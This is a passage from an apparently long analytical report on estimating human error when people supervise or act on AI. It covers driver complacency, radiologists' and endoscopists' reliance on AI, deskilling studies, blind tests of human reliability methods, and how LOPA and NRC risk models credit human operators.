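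Cameras that track a driver's gaze are the most direct way to do this. Liang and colleagues consider visual attention a strong predictor of how late a driver will respond, but they say the evidence is still emerging and note that poor lighting or anything that blocks the camera can affect the measurement. A camera would have detected that the operator in Tempe was looking away from the road, but it would be less useful with a driver who watches the road and trusts the car to brake, as in the looming model.

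Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, an article on a New York Times report from September 2026, describes the argument that better driver assistance can be more dangerous because drivers stop paying attention. Guy Mangiamele, who directs the car-testing firm AMCI Testing, said of Tesla's system that it might take 500 or 1,000 miles, "but at some point it's going to get something wrong". At an average of 40 mph, a driver whose attention fades after half an hour would have to watch for about 12 to 25 hours to catch one mistake.

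Whether a better system leads to more crashes depends on what share of its mistakes drivers were catching before. If drivers miss 20% of the mistakes and engineers make those mistakes ten times rarer, crashes from them must fall, because drivers can't miss more than 100%. If drivers miss only 2% at first, the same improvement leads to more crashes once they miss more than 20%. The argument that a better system can cause more crashes is most convincing when drivers currently catch nearly every mistake. Crash reports alone can't show what share drivers miss, because they don't record the mistakes drivers caught.

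Some crashes happen when the automation is off. In 2026 Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, who had used Tesla's system for years, wrongly assumed that it was engaged and bent down to pick up a phone. He drifted into oncoming traffic and suffered broken bones and a concussion. A count of the system's failures would omit this crash, although years of reliable service probably contributed to it.

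Driverless taxis such as Waymo's have no driver to become complacent, but people who supervise such vehicles remotely can respond too late to a silent failure, as some operators did in the Trondheim ferry experiment.

Driver assistance also catches people's mistakes. Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and credits the car with preventing a collision with a pedestrian. The car may well make that driver safer overall. But if its cameras also perform worse in the dark, it will need correcting more often at night, when the driver is less able to correct it.

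## Does reliance on AI stay stable enough to predict?

A car that detects pedestrians in the dark may protect a driver who sees poorly at night but make one with good eyesight careless. Once an analyst has rated a performance shaping factor (PSF), methods such as SPAR-H multiply everyone's error probability by the same number, however long each person has used the machine. For an AI, this multiplier is accurate only if the AI's effect on error is similar across people and over time.

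### Who gains from AI

In a 2024 study, 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's help. They rated the probability of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart, from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from a reference answer. On average the AI made almost no difference, but at the extremes, one radiologist's average error fell by 1.4 points and another's rose by 1.3. After correcting for chance variation, the researchers found that the half who benefited more improved by about 0.5 points on average, and the other half got worse by about 0.4.

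These differences are small compared with those between radiologists, whose average errors without the AI ranged from 6 to 14 points. For someone with an average error of 10 points, the two extremes would multiply the error by .86 and 1.13, whereas SPAR-H's multipliers for an interface run from .5 to 50. Radiologists who were more accurate alone were generally also more accurate with the AI. An analyst predicting a radiologist's overall accuracy with an AI should therefore start from that person's accuracy without it.

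The average is much less useful for predicting the effect of wrong advice. The AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points when its rating was within 20 points of the reference answer, but increased their error by 17 points when its rating was more than 80 points off. Only 371 ratings were that far off, compared with about 176,000 within 20 points, so they barely affected the averages.

The researchers also tried to predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict this, alone or together. When a model combined all three, the radiologists it predicted would gain more improved by .07 points, and the others by .09. In the mammography experiment, however, more experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice. Both results could be right, because someone who is slow to accept wrong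 advice may also be slow to accept good advice.

Accuracy without the AI didn't predict who would gain either. The weakest radiologists seemed to gain most when the researchers measured starting accuracy and improvement on the same cases, but the pattern was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. A radiologist who does unusually badly on some cases will probably do better on a second reading, with or without an AI. A hospital that gave the AI to whoever had the worst results last month could easily mistake that improvement for an effect of the AI.

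Later studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while an AI marks possible growths, had mixed results. A randomised trial, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found a benefit for junior doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used an AI. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a growth of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, and all seven improved. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

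But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, by the trade journalist Calafiore (2026), describes an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which the same product helped doctors at every skill level. The Norwegian trial included only six experienced doctors, so it could have missed a small benefit. The evidence that novices benefit is fairly consistent, but an analyst has little basis for choosing a multiplier for experts.

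### Trust over minutes and hours

Bad experiences can change people's trust in a machine within a single session. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, recruited 72 volunteers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to drive a simulated Level 3 car, and analysed results from 50 of them after leaving out invalid runs. Each session lasted about 90 minutes and included four drives of about five minutes. On each drive, the car followed another vehicle at a safe distance and then, after two to four minutes, began to tailgate it. The traffic was light or heavy, and the driver either did or did not get a visual warning to brake. Everyone drove in all four conditions, in varying order, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each:

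| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

Heavy traffic lowered trust by 0.6 points when there was a warning but had no effect without one. A model with one fixed effect for traffic and another for warnings would predict trust incorrectly.

Before the session, 74% of the drivers agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle; afterwards, 28% did. The share who thought automation made them safer than manual driving fell from 58% to 24%. These results measure trust, not error rates. A driver who trusts the car less may watch it more carefully and catch more failures, or may grab the wheel when nothing is wrong. Correa-Jullian and colleagues plan to combine the trust ratings with reaction times and crashes.

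The size of the fall partly reflects the experiment's design, because the car failed on every drive and no comparison group drove a car that worked properly. On real roads a driver may go months without seeing a failure, and trust may grow during that time. The American radiologists who used an AI to find blood clots rejected fewer of its flags over time, until the rate levelled off. An estimate made once people are used to an AI may therefore stay accurate for longer than one made in the first few weeks.

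The effect of an AI may even vary over a working day. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, sorted 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's daily schedule. They compared the *adenoma detection rate*, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous:

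| | First three of the day | Fourth to seventh |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |

Early in the day, the detection rate with the AI was about 1.27 times the rate without it, but later in the day it was 0.98 times. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors grew tired of the AI's alerts, though they didn't measure fatigue. Patients with later appointments may also have differed, but doctors working without the AI showed no such decline.

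### Detection before and after AI in Poland

Using an AI for months might also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using an AI to find growths. The clinics were in a trial in which the AI was automatically switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

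The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The clinics also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so they took more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Osmani also doubts that doctors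 with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

The colonoscopies with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If the AI helped at all and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen. The doctors may have become less careful even when the AI was on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

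One of the weaker objections, from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell 20%, from .54 to .43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about .06, with a margin of error of .03 either way, so a 20% fall could have gone unnoticed.

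Even if the fall was real, converting it to a human error probability (HEP) requires knowing what proportion of patients had adenomas. If 40% had them throughout, doctors missed adenomas in 29% of those patients before the fall and 44% after it, a multiplier of 1.5. If 60% had them throughout, the miss rate rose from 53% to 63%, a multiplier of 1.2. If the proportion with adenomas fell from 40% to about 32%, the miss rate stayed the same.

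The fall also varied between clinics and doctors. At the clinic with the highest starting rate, detection fell by 12 points, from 39.7%. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall at the best clinics may have been regression to the mean, a return to normal after an unusually good period. Regression to the mean can also make weak radiologists appear to gain most from AI.

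van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer a more favourable interpretation. They think that doctors with a reliable AI may spend less effort looking for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about the growths they find. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In a published reply, the Polish researchers described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

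### Later evidence on skill loss

The Norwegian trial tested for a lasting loss of skill by taking the AI away in its final phase. The experienced doctors then found growths of at least 5 mm in 27.2% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.3% before they had used the AI. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the three with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the final phase, and adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy removed nearly all of the rise. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

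The Polish and Norwegian results may be consistent, although *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls them inconsistent. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may have worn off. A hospital whose AI breaks down for an afternoon is more like the Polish clinics.

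A three-year study of 53 doctors also tested people who were still using an AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in colonoscopies without AI, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. Three years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill, but probably not a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with an AI later did better work, though it covered only six doctors. In October 2026, Sánchez reported finding direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

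Experiments outside medicine more often find harm, but mainly to learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Those who had used an AI did worse on later problems without it and were less persistent. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a trial in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz about it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%.

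In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. That result is harder to interpret because people chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) says that the experiments on learning don't establish lasting skill loss. An engineer who never learned how some code works hasn't lost a skill. Lenharo does give one example of experienced workers forgetting, in which accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade couldn't do several routine tasks once they no longer had it. The system wasn't an AI, but a decade is a much more realistic period than three months for forgetting a job.

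For a risk analyst, skill loss matters most when the AI is off. If skill loss raises a doctor's unaided error rate from .20 to .30, the doctor makes 50% more errors without the AI. When the AI is on and wrong, and the degree of dependence is .45, THERP's formula puts the doctor's error rate at .56 before the loss and about .62 after it. The increase is smaller because the doctor was already repeating many of the AI's mistakes. Declining skills are therefore a bigger problem for drivers who have to take over, or for a hospital during a computer failure, than for someone who always works with the AI.

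### What a software update changes

An update to the AI can immediately make an estimate wrong, even if the people using the AI haven't changed. The update changes which cases the AI gets wrong, as the update to the mammography AI did, while users still check for the old version's mistakes.

In this invented example, an AI looks for blood clots in 10,000 lung scans. The old version often missed clots near the edge of the lung, and the doctors have learned to look there. They miss only 20% of the AI's mistakes at the edge but 80% of its mistakes elsewhere. The new version makes half as many mistakes in total:

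| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes at the edge | 80 | 10 |
| AI's mistakes elsewhere | 20 | 40 |
| Mistakes the doctors miss | 32 | 34 |
| Doctors' HEP | .32 | .68 |

An analyst who kept the old HEP of .32 would expect the doctors to miss 16 of the new version's 50 mistakes, but they would miss 34. Patients are slightly worse off with the better AI because the doctors' habits still suit the old version.

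The doctors can learn new habits only from mistakes they notice. In this example they notice eight of the 40 mistakes away from the edge. If 20 doctors share the 10,000 scans equally, most of them will notice none. They could learn faster if the supplier published the kinds of cases in which the new version does worse, or if the hospital ran both versions on old scans and showed doctors where the versions differed.

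### Revising an estimate as data arrive

Defenders of prediction can reply that an analyst can express an HEP as a distribution instead of a fixed number. The distribution gives a probability for each possible value, and the analyst can revise it as results come in. Swain and Guttmann already gave ranges for their figures. Correa-Jullian and colleagues want risk models for automated cars to treat trust as something that changes with the driver's experience and that researchers can remeasure.

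Suppose a hospital plants 100 errors in an AI's advice and its doctors accept 30 of them. A few months later they accept 12 of 20 new ones. Adding the results together gives 42 out of 120, or 35%, with a 95% range of about 27% to 44%. If the supplier updated the AI between the two tests, the earlier results should count for less. Giving them a fifth of their weight makes them count as 6 out of 20. The combined estimate is then 18 out of 40, or 45%, with a range of about 30% to 60%.

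The choice of weight moved the estimate by 10 points, and the analyst can't tell from the two tests which weight is right. To choose it from evidence, the hospital would need results from before and after several earlier updates, which would show how much acceptance usually changes. Until then, the analyst could give the old results no weight after an update, but the range would be very wide.

More data also won't remove the differences between people. If half the doctors accept 10% of wrong advice and half accept 50%, a large test will show an average close to 30%, but no doctor will be near that rate. The analyst needs one distribution for the average, which narrows as results accumulate, and another for individual doctors' rates, which may stay wide.

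Tracking each doctor separately would take too long. To have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a researcher needs about 820 colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. The four Polish clinics together did nearly that many in the three months before they introduced AI. A single doctor there did an average of about 42 in three months, and at that rate would need almost five years to do 820 before the change and almost five more to do 820 after it.

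van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. The Polish trial's automatic switching would make this easy, because the days without AI keep providing a current unaided error rate. If the AI really helps, patients seen on those days lose the benefit, so a hospital would want as few of them as the statistics allow. It would still have to plant errors to learn how often doctors accept wrong advice, and record the software version with every result so that the analyst knows which results an update has made out of date.

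## How accurate have human reliability predictions been?

Human reliability methods are meant to give analysts a first estimate of how often people will make errors, which they can revise as results arrive. Researchers have tested these methods against known error rates and against the performance of reactor crews in simulators. Analysts know reactor work well and its equipment changes slowly, so methods that predict poorly there are unlikely to do better for people who oversee or act on AI.

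In the 1980 draft, Swain and Guttmann made only modest claims for their figures, which they considered adequate for judging the relative merits of different designs and for rough comparisons. Few of the figures were measurements, so any test of THERP is partly a test of Swain and Guttmann's judgement.

### Thirty known error rates

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues chose 30 tasks with known error rates, nearly all observed in plants or simulators. Bell and Holroyd report that 30 practitioners then estimated the error rate for every task without knowing the true values. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used JHEDI, a quick screening method. Bell and Holroyd call the test independent, although Kirwan had developed JHEDI.

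On average, 72% of a practitioner's estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true rate. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors* gives a range of 60% to 87%, or 18 to 26 of the 30 tasks. The estimates of 23 practitioners correlated significantly with the true rates. None of the three methods clearly did better than the others.

A factor of 10 is a wide margin. If the true rate is .01, any estimate from .001 to .1 counts as a success. Although 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10, only about 39% were within a factor of 3 if the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, centred on the true rate.

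Someone with no skill could also do fairly well on this measure. Suppose the true rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between .001 and 1. A person who answered .03 for every task would be within a factor of 10 about two thirds of the time. But those answers wouldn't correlate with the true rates, so the correlations are better evidence of skill than the 72% figure.

The tasks were also relatively easy to analyse because they were mostly routine work with familiar rules. Kirwan left out problems that people had to solve from their own understanding. THERP users still had trouble assessing the few tasks that involved thinking or diagnosis, and HEART users had trouble assessing deliberate rule-breaking. Judging an AI's advice is closer to diagnosis than to routine work. The practitioners also judged their own accuracy poorly, and were overconfident about as often as underconfident.

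### Reactor crews at Halden

The most thorough test of predictions about diagnosis took place at a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how 14 licensed crews responded to simulated accidents and how 13 teams of analysts tried to predict which tasks the crews would fail. The analysts' methods included THERP, HEART, SPAR-H, CREAM and ATHEANA.

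The crews didn't know in advance what events they would face. The staff who analysed their performance hadn't seen the predictions, and the people who assessed the predictions didn't see the crews' results until they had finished their assessment.

The crews faced two kinds of accident, each with a simple and a difficult version. In the first, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to work out which generator was leaking and isolate it. In the difficult version, the radiation indicators that normally help had failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not manage it. In the second, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start an emergency form of cooling before the generators ran dry. In the difficult version, two of the three water-level readings were wrong, and 7 of 10 crews started the cooling too late.

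The screens in that second accident still showed how the water levels were changing. The NRC found that crews were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply that they didn't question the readings. A doctor busy acting on an AI's diagnosis could overlook a contradictory test result in the same way.

The analysts disagreed widely about the same tasks, despite having detailed descriptions of them. Without the highest and lowest values, their estimates typically spanned a factor of about 100 for the burst-tube tasks and slightly more than 10 for the lost-water tasks. No method gave consistently high or low estimates, so a regulator can't assume that one of them always gives a safe overestimate.

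Many teams underestimated the hardest tasks. One example comes from a team that used ASEP, a shortened form of THERP that Swain published in 1987 and meant to be pessimistic. The only validation that Bell and Holroyd found for it was Swain's own, which compared its results with THERP's. At Halden its estimates included these:

| Task | Predicted HEP | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest task after a burst tube | .025 | All |
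| Lower the reactor's pressure, difficult version | .025 | 2 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure, simple version | .004 | 1 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before core damage, after missing the first deadline | .312 | 0 of 7 |

For the burst-tube tasks, the team assumed that a crew with the right procedure would understand the situation, so it counted only mistakes in carrying out the procedure. For the lost-water tasks, it included diagnosis and predicted the crews' difficulties better. However, it made the opposite mistake in the last row, partly because it allowed too little time for diagnosis.

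Most teams were too pessimistic about that last task because they used THERP's rules for dependence. All seven crews that missed the first deadline still started the cooling before the core was damaged. The NRC concludes that analysts should consider what new information a crew gets after a failure, as well as whether the same people are following the same procedure. The seven recoveries are strong evidence against high dependence, which would give less than a 1% chance of seven successes in a row, but not against moderate dependence, which would give a chance of about a third.

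The small number of crews limited the whole study. The NRC calculated that when none of 14 crews fails a task, the human error probability could be anywhere from .0001 to .13, so the results can't separate good predictions from bad ones for easy tasks. Small samples also make it hard to show that clinicians almost never accept an AI's mistakes.

The NRC therefore gave more weight to whether the analysts ranked the tasks correctly. It judged the true order from the crews' difficulties as well as their failures. Taken together, the teams' estimates followed that order for the four hardest burst-tube tasks. Individual teams often got the order wrong, or gave similar HEPs to tasks of very different difficulty. Some described the difficulties well but did not raise their estimates to match. The collective ranking by 13 teams is encouraging, but a plant or hospital would normally hire only one.

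### Analysts using the same method

Two analysts may disagree because of their methods or their own judgement. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) lists inconsistency between practitioners and differing assumptions between methods as frequent criticisms of the field.

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 15 teams to analyse work at a German reactor. At first the teams divided the work so differently that nobody could compare their results. The organisers then asked every team to estimate the probability of the same errors, and finally of a single error defined in detail. The estimates moved closer together but still differed considerably. Teams using THERP looked up the same error in different tables, or chose different entries from the same table.

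The Halden study couldn't settle the question because nearly every team used a different method. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up at an American plant's training simulator. Of the nine teams, two used ASEP, two used SPAR-H, two used ATHEANA, two used a set of methods from the Electric Power Research Institute, and one used a hybrid. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

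The researchers collected results from only four crews on four tasks. All four crews failed the hardest task, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two. Two teams using the same method usually gave estimates within a factor of 10 of each other. The two SPAR-H teams agreed less than pairs using other methods, which is discouraging because SPAR-H is one of the easiest methods to apply to an AI alert.

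Most estimates ranked the four tasks correctly by difficulty, apart from some confusion between the two hardest. Someone ranking them at random would do that well only one time in 12, so this was probably not luck. But many teams again underestimated how often people would err on the hardest task. For the easiest task, a few estimates were far below the rest, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that analysts don't agree on how often people err in good conditions.

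The methods left many decisions to the analysts, who differed over how much time a crew would need, which conditions mattered, how severe those conditions were and whether to assume that somebody would correct an error. Some relied heavily on what the trainers told them, which sometimes made their predictions worse. Studying a task in more detail usually helped analysts understand it, but didn't always improve their numerical estimates.

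An analyst of AI-assisted work would face even more of these decisions, such as how to rate an alert that is easy to read but sometimes wrong.

Agreement was somewhat better in the American study than at Halden. The plant visits may have helped, and the analysts may have found American crews easier to predict. Some of the analysts had also taken part at Halden, and most knew its results. If that experience was the reason, analysts can improve by learning how their predictions turned out, though in ordinary practice they rarely find out.

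### Newer data

Better data could reduce disagreement about the starting values. A review of about 35,000 papers found 175 usable sources of data, and most were consistent with HEART's original base probabilities. The main gaps in the data were at very low and very high error probabilities. A safety case for an AI needs very low error probabilities, and people who receive wrong advice from an AI are often very likely to err.

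The NRC has gathered data on a similar scale for its IDHEAS methods. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra sort results from nuclear plants, other industries and laboratory experiments into 27 tables, 20 of which cover the effects of single conditions. The collection includes expert judgements as well as observed errors. Xing and colleagues say that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to make regulators' decisions less reliable.

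Other programmes collect new observations. The NRC's SACADA system records how crews perform in simulator training, and Korean researchers developed HuREX to extract error rates from simulator records. SHEEP uses simplified simulators, which makes it practical to test students as well as professional operators. Yang and Park's estimates of dependence came from students using this kind of simulator.

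Some of the newer figures come from digital control rooms, where operators work at computer screens instead of panels of switches. In EMBRACE, the Korean method based on such data, the error probability for a diagnosis is .00216, about a fifth of SPAR-H's .01. EMBRACE's figure is for one small step in a procedure and SPAR-H's is for a whole diagnosis, so the difference doesn't show that screens make diagnosis five times as reliable. Bye (2018), in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned*, still listed the comparison between digital and analogue systems as a basic question to be answered with data. Digital control rooms are also only a partial guide to work with AI, because a screen can display readings without offering a diagnosis.

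### A blind test for work with AI

Researchers could test predictions about AI much as they tested predictions about reactor crews. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* offers the Halden study as a template. Its lessons include defining each failure clearly, comparing the analysts' reasoning as well as their numbers, and expressing the results of different methods in common terms.

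Suppose the test concerns radiologists who use an AI to look for tumours. The organisers would first define the failures, such as not recommending further tests when the AI has missed a tumour. Several teams would then apply each method. They could inspect the software, see its accuracy on old scans and interview radiologists, but would not see any results from the trial. Each team would submit its predictions before the trial began:

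- the error rate without the AI, with correct advice and with wrong advice
- the order of the conditions from safest to most dangerous, for example with the AI's marks visible from the start or hidden until after a first reading
- a range for each rate that the team is 90% sure contains the true value

A different group would run the trial without seeing the predictions. If the teams' 90% ranges were well calibrated, about nine in ten would contain the observed error rate. The organisers could also ask the teams which error rates would change after a software update, then repeat the test once the update was made.

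This test could be far more precise than Halden, because a radiologist can read many scans in the time a crew takes to handle one accident. If 40 radiologists each saw ten wrong outputs, and the correlation between one radiologist's responses was .1, the 400 readings would be equivalent to about 210 independent ones. An estimated error rate of 30% would then have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

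Drivers are harder to test because they soon learn to expect silent failures. If each driver can experience only one, the organisers need about 200 drivers to measure a 10% driver error rate to within about four percentage points. The drivers should also have had time to get used to the system.

Kirwan's factor of 10 would be useless as a measure of success here. With a misleading interface and otherwise ordinary conditions, SPAR-H gives a human error probability of .5. In experiments with wrong advice, clinicians' error rates have ranged from about 33%, among radiology residents, to about 80%, among inexperienced radiologists. SPAR-H's .5 is within a factor of 2 of both, but so is any prediction of .5 for a true rate between 25% and 100%. A hospital couldn't use it to work out whether its doctors will catch two thirds of the AI's mistakes or only a fifth. The organisers should measure the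 gap between predicted and observed error rates in percentage points, and check whether the methods predict which groups and designs do better.

Tests of human reliability methods should also compare them with simpler predictions. These could include the assumption that people err as often with wrong advice as they do alone, the average error rate from earlier experiments with other AIs, and the guesses of experienced radiologists who have never heard of human reliability analysis. A method that can't beat these isn't worth the cost of an analyst. The experiment in which radiologists classified mammograms with wrong suggestions could have been a small test of this kind if analysts had written down their predictions beforehand.

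### Ranking risks and setting a number

The tests give more support to the modest claim in the 1980 draft than to the use of a single HEP as a fact. Even so, how reliable a ranking is depends on how different the two tasks are. If an analyst's errors are as widely spread as the 72% in Kirwan's test implies, and the errors on two tasks are independent, the chance of ranking the tasks correctly is as follows:

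| True difference between the tasks | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 64% |
| Factor of 10 | 78% |
| Factor of 100 | 94% |

These figures probably understate how accurately analysts can compare two versions of the same task, because errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out. But the analyst still has to know which differences between the versions matter. In one experiment, 48 people ran a simulated factory under 12 sets of conditions. The overall error rate was .029, and two methods came close to it, one with an estimate of .037 and the other with estimates between .016 and .024. But when judges ranked the 12 conditions by difficulty, their ranking correlated only .38 with the true one. The judges, who had no training in reliability analysis, expected the number of tasks to matter most, but motivation and the amount of information mattered more.

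A regulator who wants an absolute number needs a large safety margin. With the same spread of errors, an estimate must be about 1/33 of a limit for the regulator to be roughly 95% sure that the true rate is below that limit. To meet a limit of .01, the predicted HEP must be about .0003. Many ordinary tasks can't meet that, and someone reading wrong advice from an AI certainly can't.

Even the ASEP team's estimate of .025 for the task that every crew failed was better than the zero that a risk model assumes when it leaves people out. Averaging five teams' estimates would give a result within a factor of 10 of the true rate about 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a single team, if the teams' errors were independent. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the teams share, and both simulator studies found that many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. For people who work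 with AI, the hardest tasks are likely to be the cases in which the AI is wrong and looks right.

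## What numbers safety rules assign to human oversight

Engineers have to decide whether a plant or a car is safe enough before accurate predictions of human error are available. In process plants, nuclear power and car design, they already assign a figure or a grade to how well people will respond. The European Union's AI Act and the latest American guidance on software that advises doctors both deal with over-reliance, but neither requires such a figure.

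### One credit for the operator

Chemical engineers often use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA), a simple risk calculation in which they round most figures to a power of ten. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed.

Suppose a valve sticks open once in ten years and starts to overfill a tank. An alarm sounds, and an operator should close another valve by hand, but this response fails one time in ten. A separate automatic cut-off fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one overflow in 100,000 years, it needs another safeguard.

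Safety rules usually assign a probability of .1 that an operator's response to an alarm fails. This is a thousand times as high as Swain and Guttmann's .0001 for missing an alarm that sounds alone, partly because it covers the whole response, including the alarm itself, the operator's decision and the action.

The credit comes with conditions. Slides from Purdue University require an alarm that alerts the operator rather than just a reading on a screen, a place where someone is always on duty, and procedures and training for the response. Training doesn't count as a safeguard by itself, and analysts credit the operator only once, however many alarms sound. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* adds that a company must show that each safeguard achieves the probability claimed for it, and must audit it periodically. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety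 Studies* describes a tool for checking whether the .1 is justified for an operator. The analyst works out how long the operator needs to decide and act, and rates performance shaping factors. The tool doesn't cover claims of .01.

The safeguard must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. If a plant's control system fails and that system was also supposed to raise the alarm, the analyst gives the operator no credit for responding to it. With AI, the software that makes the mistake is often also the software that would have to warn somebody. Under LOPA's rules, the operator in Tempe would have received no credit for catching the car's failure to brake. A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis would receive none either, since no alarm sounds when the diagnosis is wrong.

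Process Improvement Institute reports that some companies never credit operators with reducing risk, partly because their error rates are hard to estimate and measure. Even showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is no higher than 0.1 takes 29 successful responses in a row, and operators who know a drill is coming will probably do better than they would in a real emergency.

### Human error in the NRC's risk models

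The NRC has a computer risk model of each American reactor. When inspectors find a fault, such as a pump that had been out of order, analysts put it into the model and calculate how much it raised the risk of core damage. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for these analysts, explains how to include human failure events in the models alongside failures of pumps and valves.

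In an invented example, a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years. One of its two emergency pumps has been broken all year, and the other fails 2% of the time. If the second pump fails, operators have to start a last backup cooling system by hand, with an HEP of .01. The broken pump then raises the frequency of core damage to about .01 × .02 × .01, or two in a million per year. With an HEP of .1, the frequency would be 20 in a million per year.

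The NRC grades such findings green, white, yellow or red, and each boundary between grades is ten times the one before. The first result is white and the second is yellow, which brings closer inspection. A tenfold error in the HEP can therefore change how the NRC responds, and in Kirwan's test more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

The models' standard human error probabilities (HEPs) are industry averages. They appear in SPAR-H format, but the models' developers didn't use SPAR-H to derive them. An analyst who knows the details of an event can recalculate its HEP with SPAR-H or IDHEAS-ECA, but should consult a specialist before adding a new human failure event.

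The handbook also sets a minimum HEP of .00001 for a single human failure event in normal use. At lower values, rare causes of failure that analysts usually leave out would start to matter. One example is Three Mile Island, where the crew had many hours to respond and still made mistakes. Analysts can go down to .000001 only for a familiar, well-practised response with ample time, many cues, good procedures and no distractions. They should expect most HEPs after an accident has begun to lie between .0001 and .1.

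The same floor of .00001 applies to several human failures together, unless the analyst has a good reason to think they are independent. Three human error probabilities of .01 multiply to .000001, so the analyst would normally raise the result to .00001. Nobody measured this floor. Showing by direct count that people fail less than once in 100,000 times would take about 300,000 responses without a failure. The floor protects against overconfidence in the calculation, and a rule for AI could include one for the same reason.

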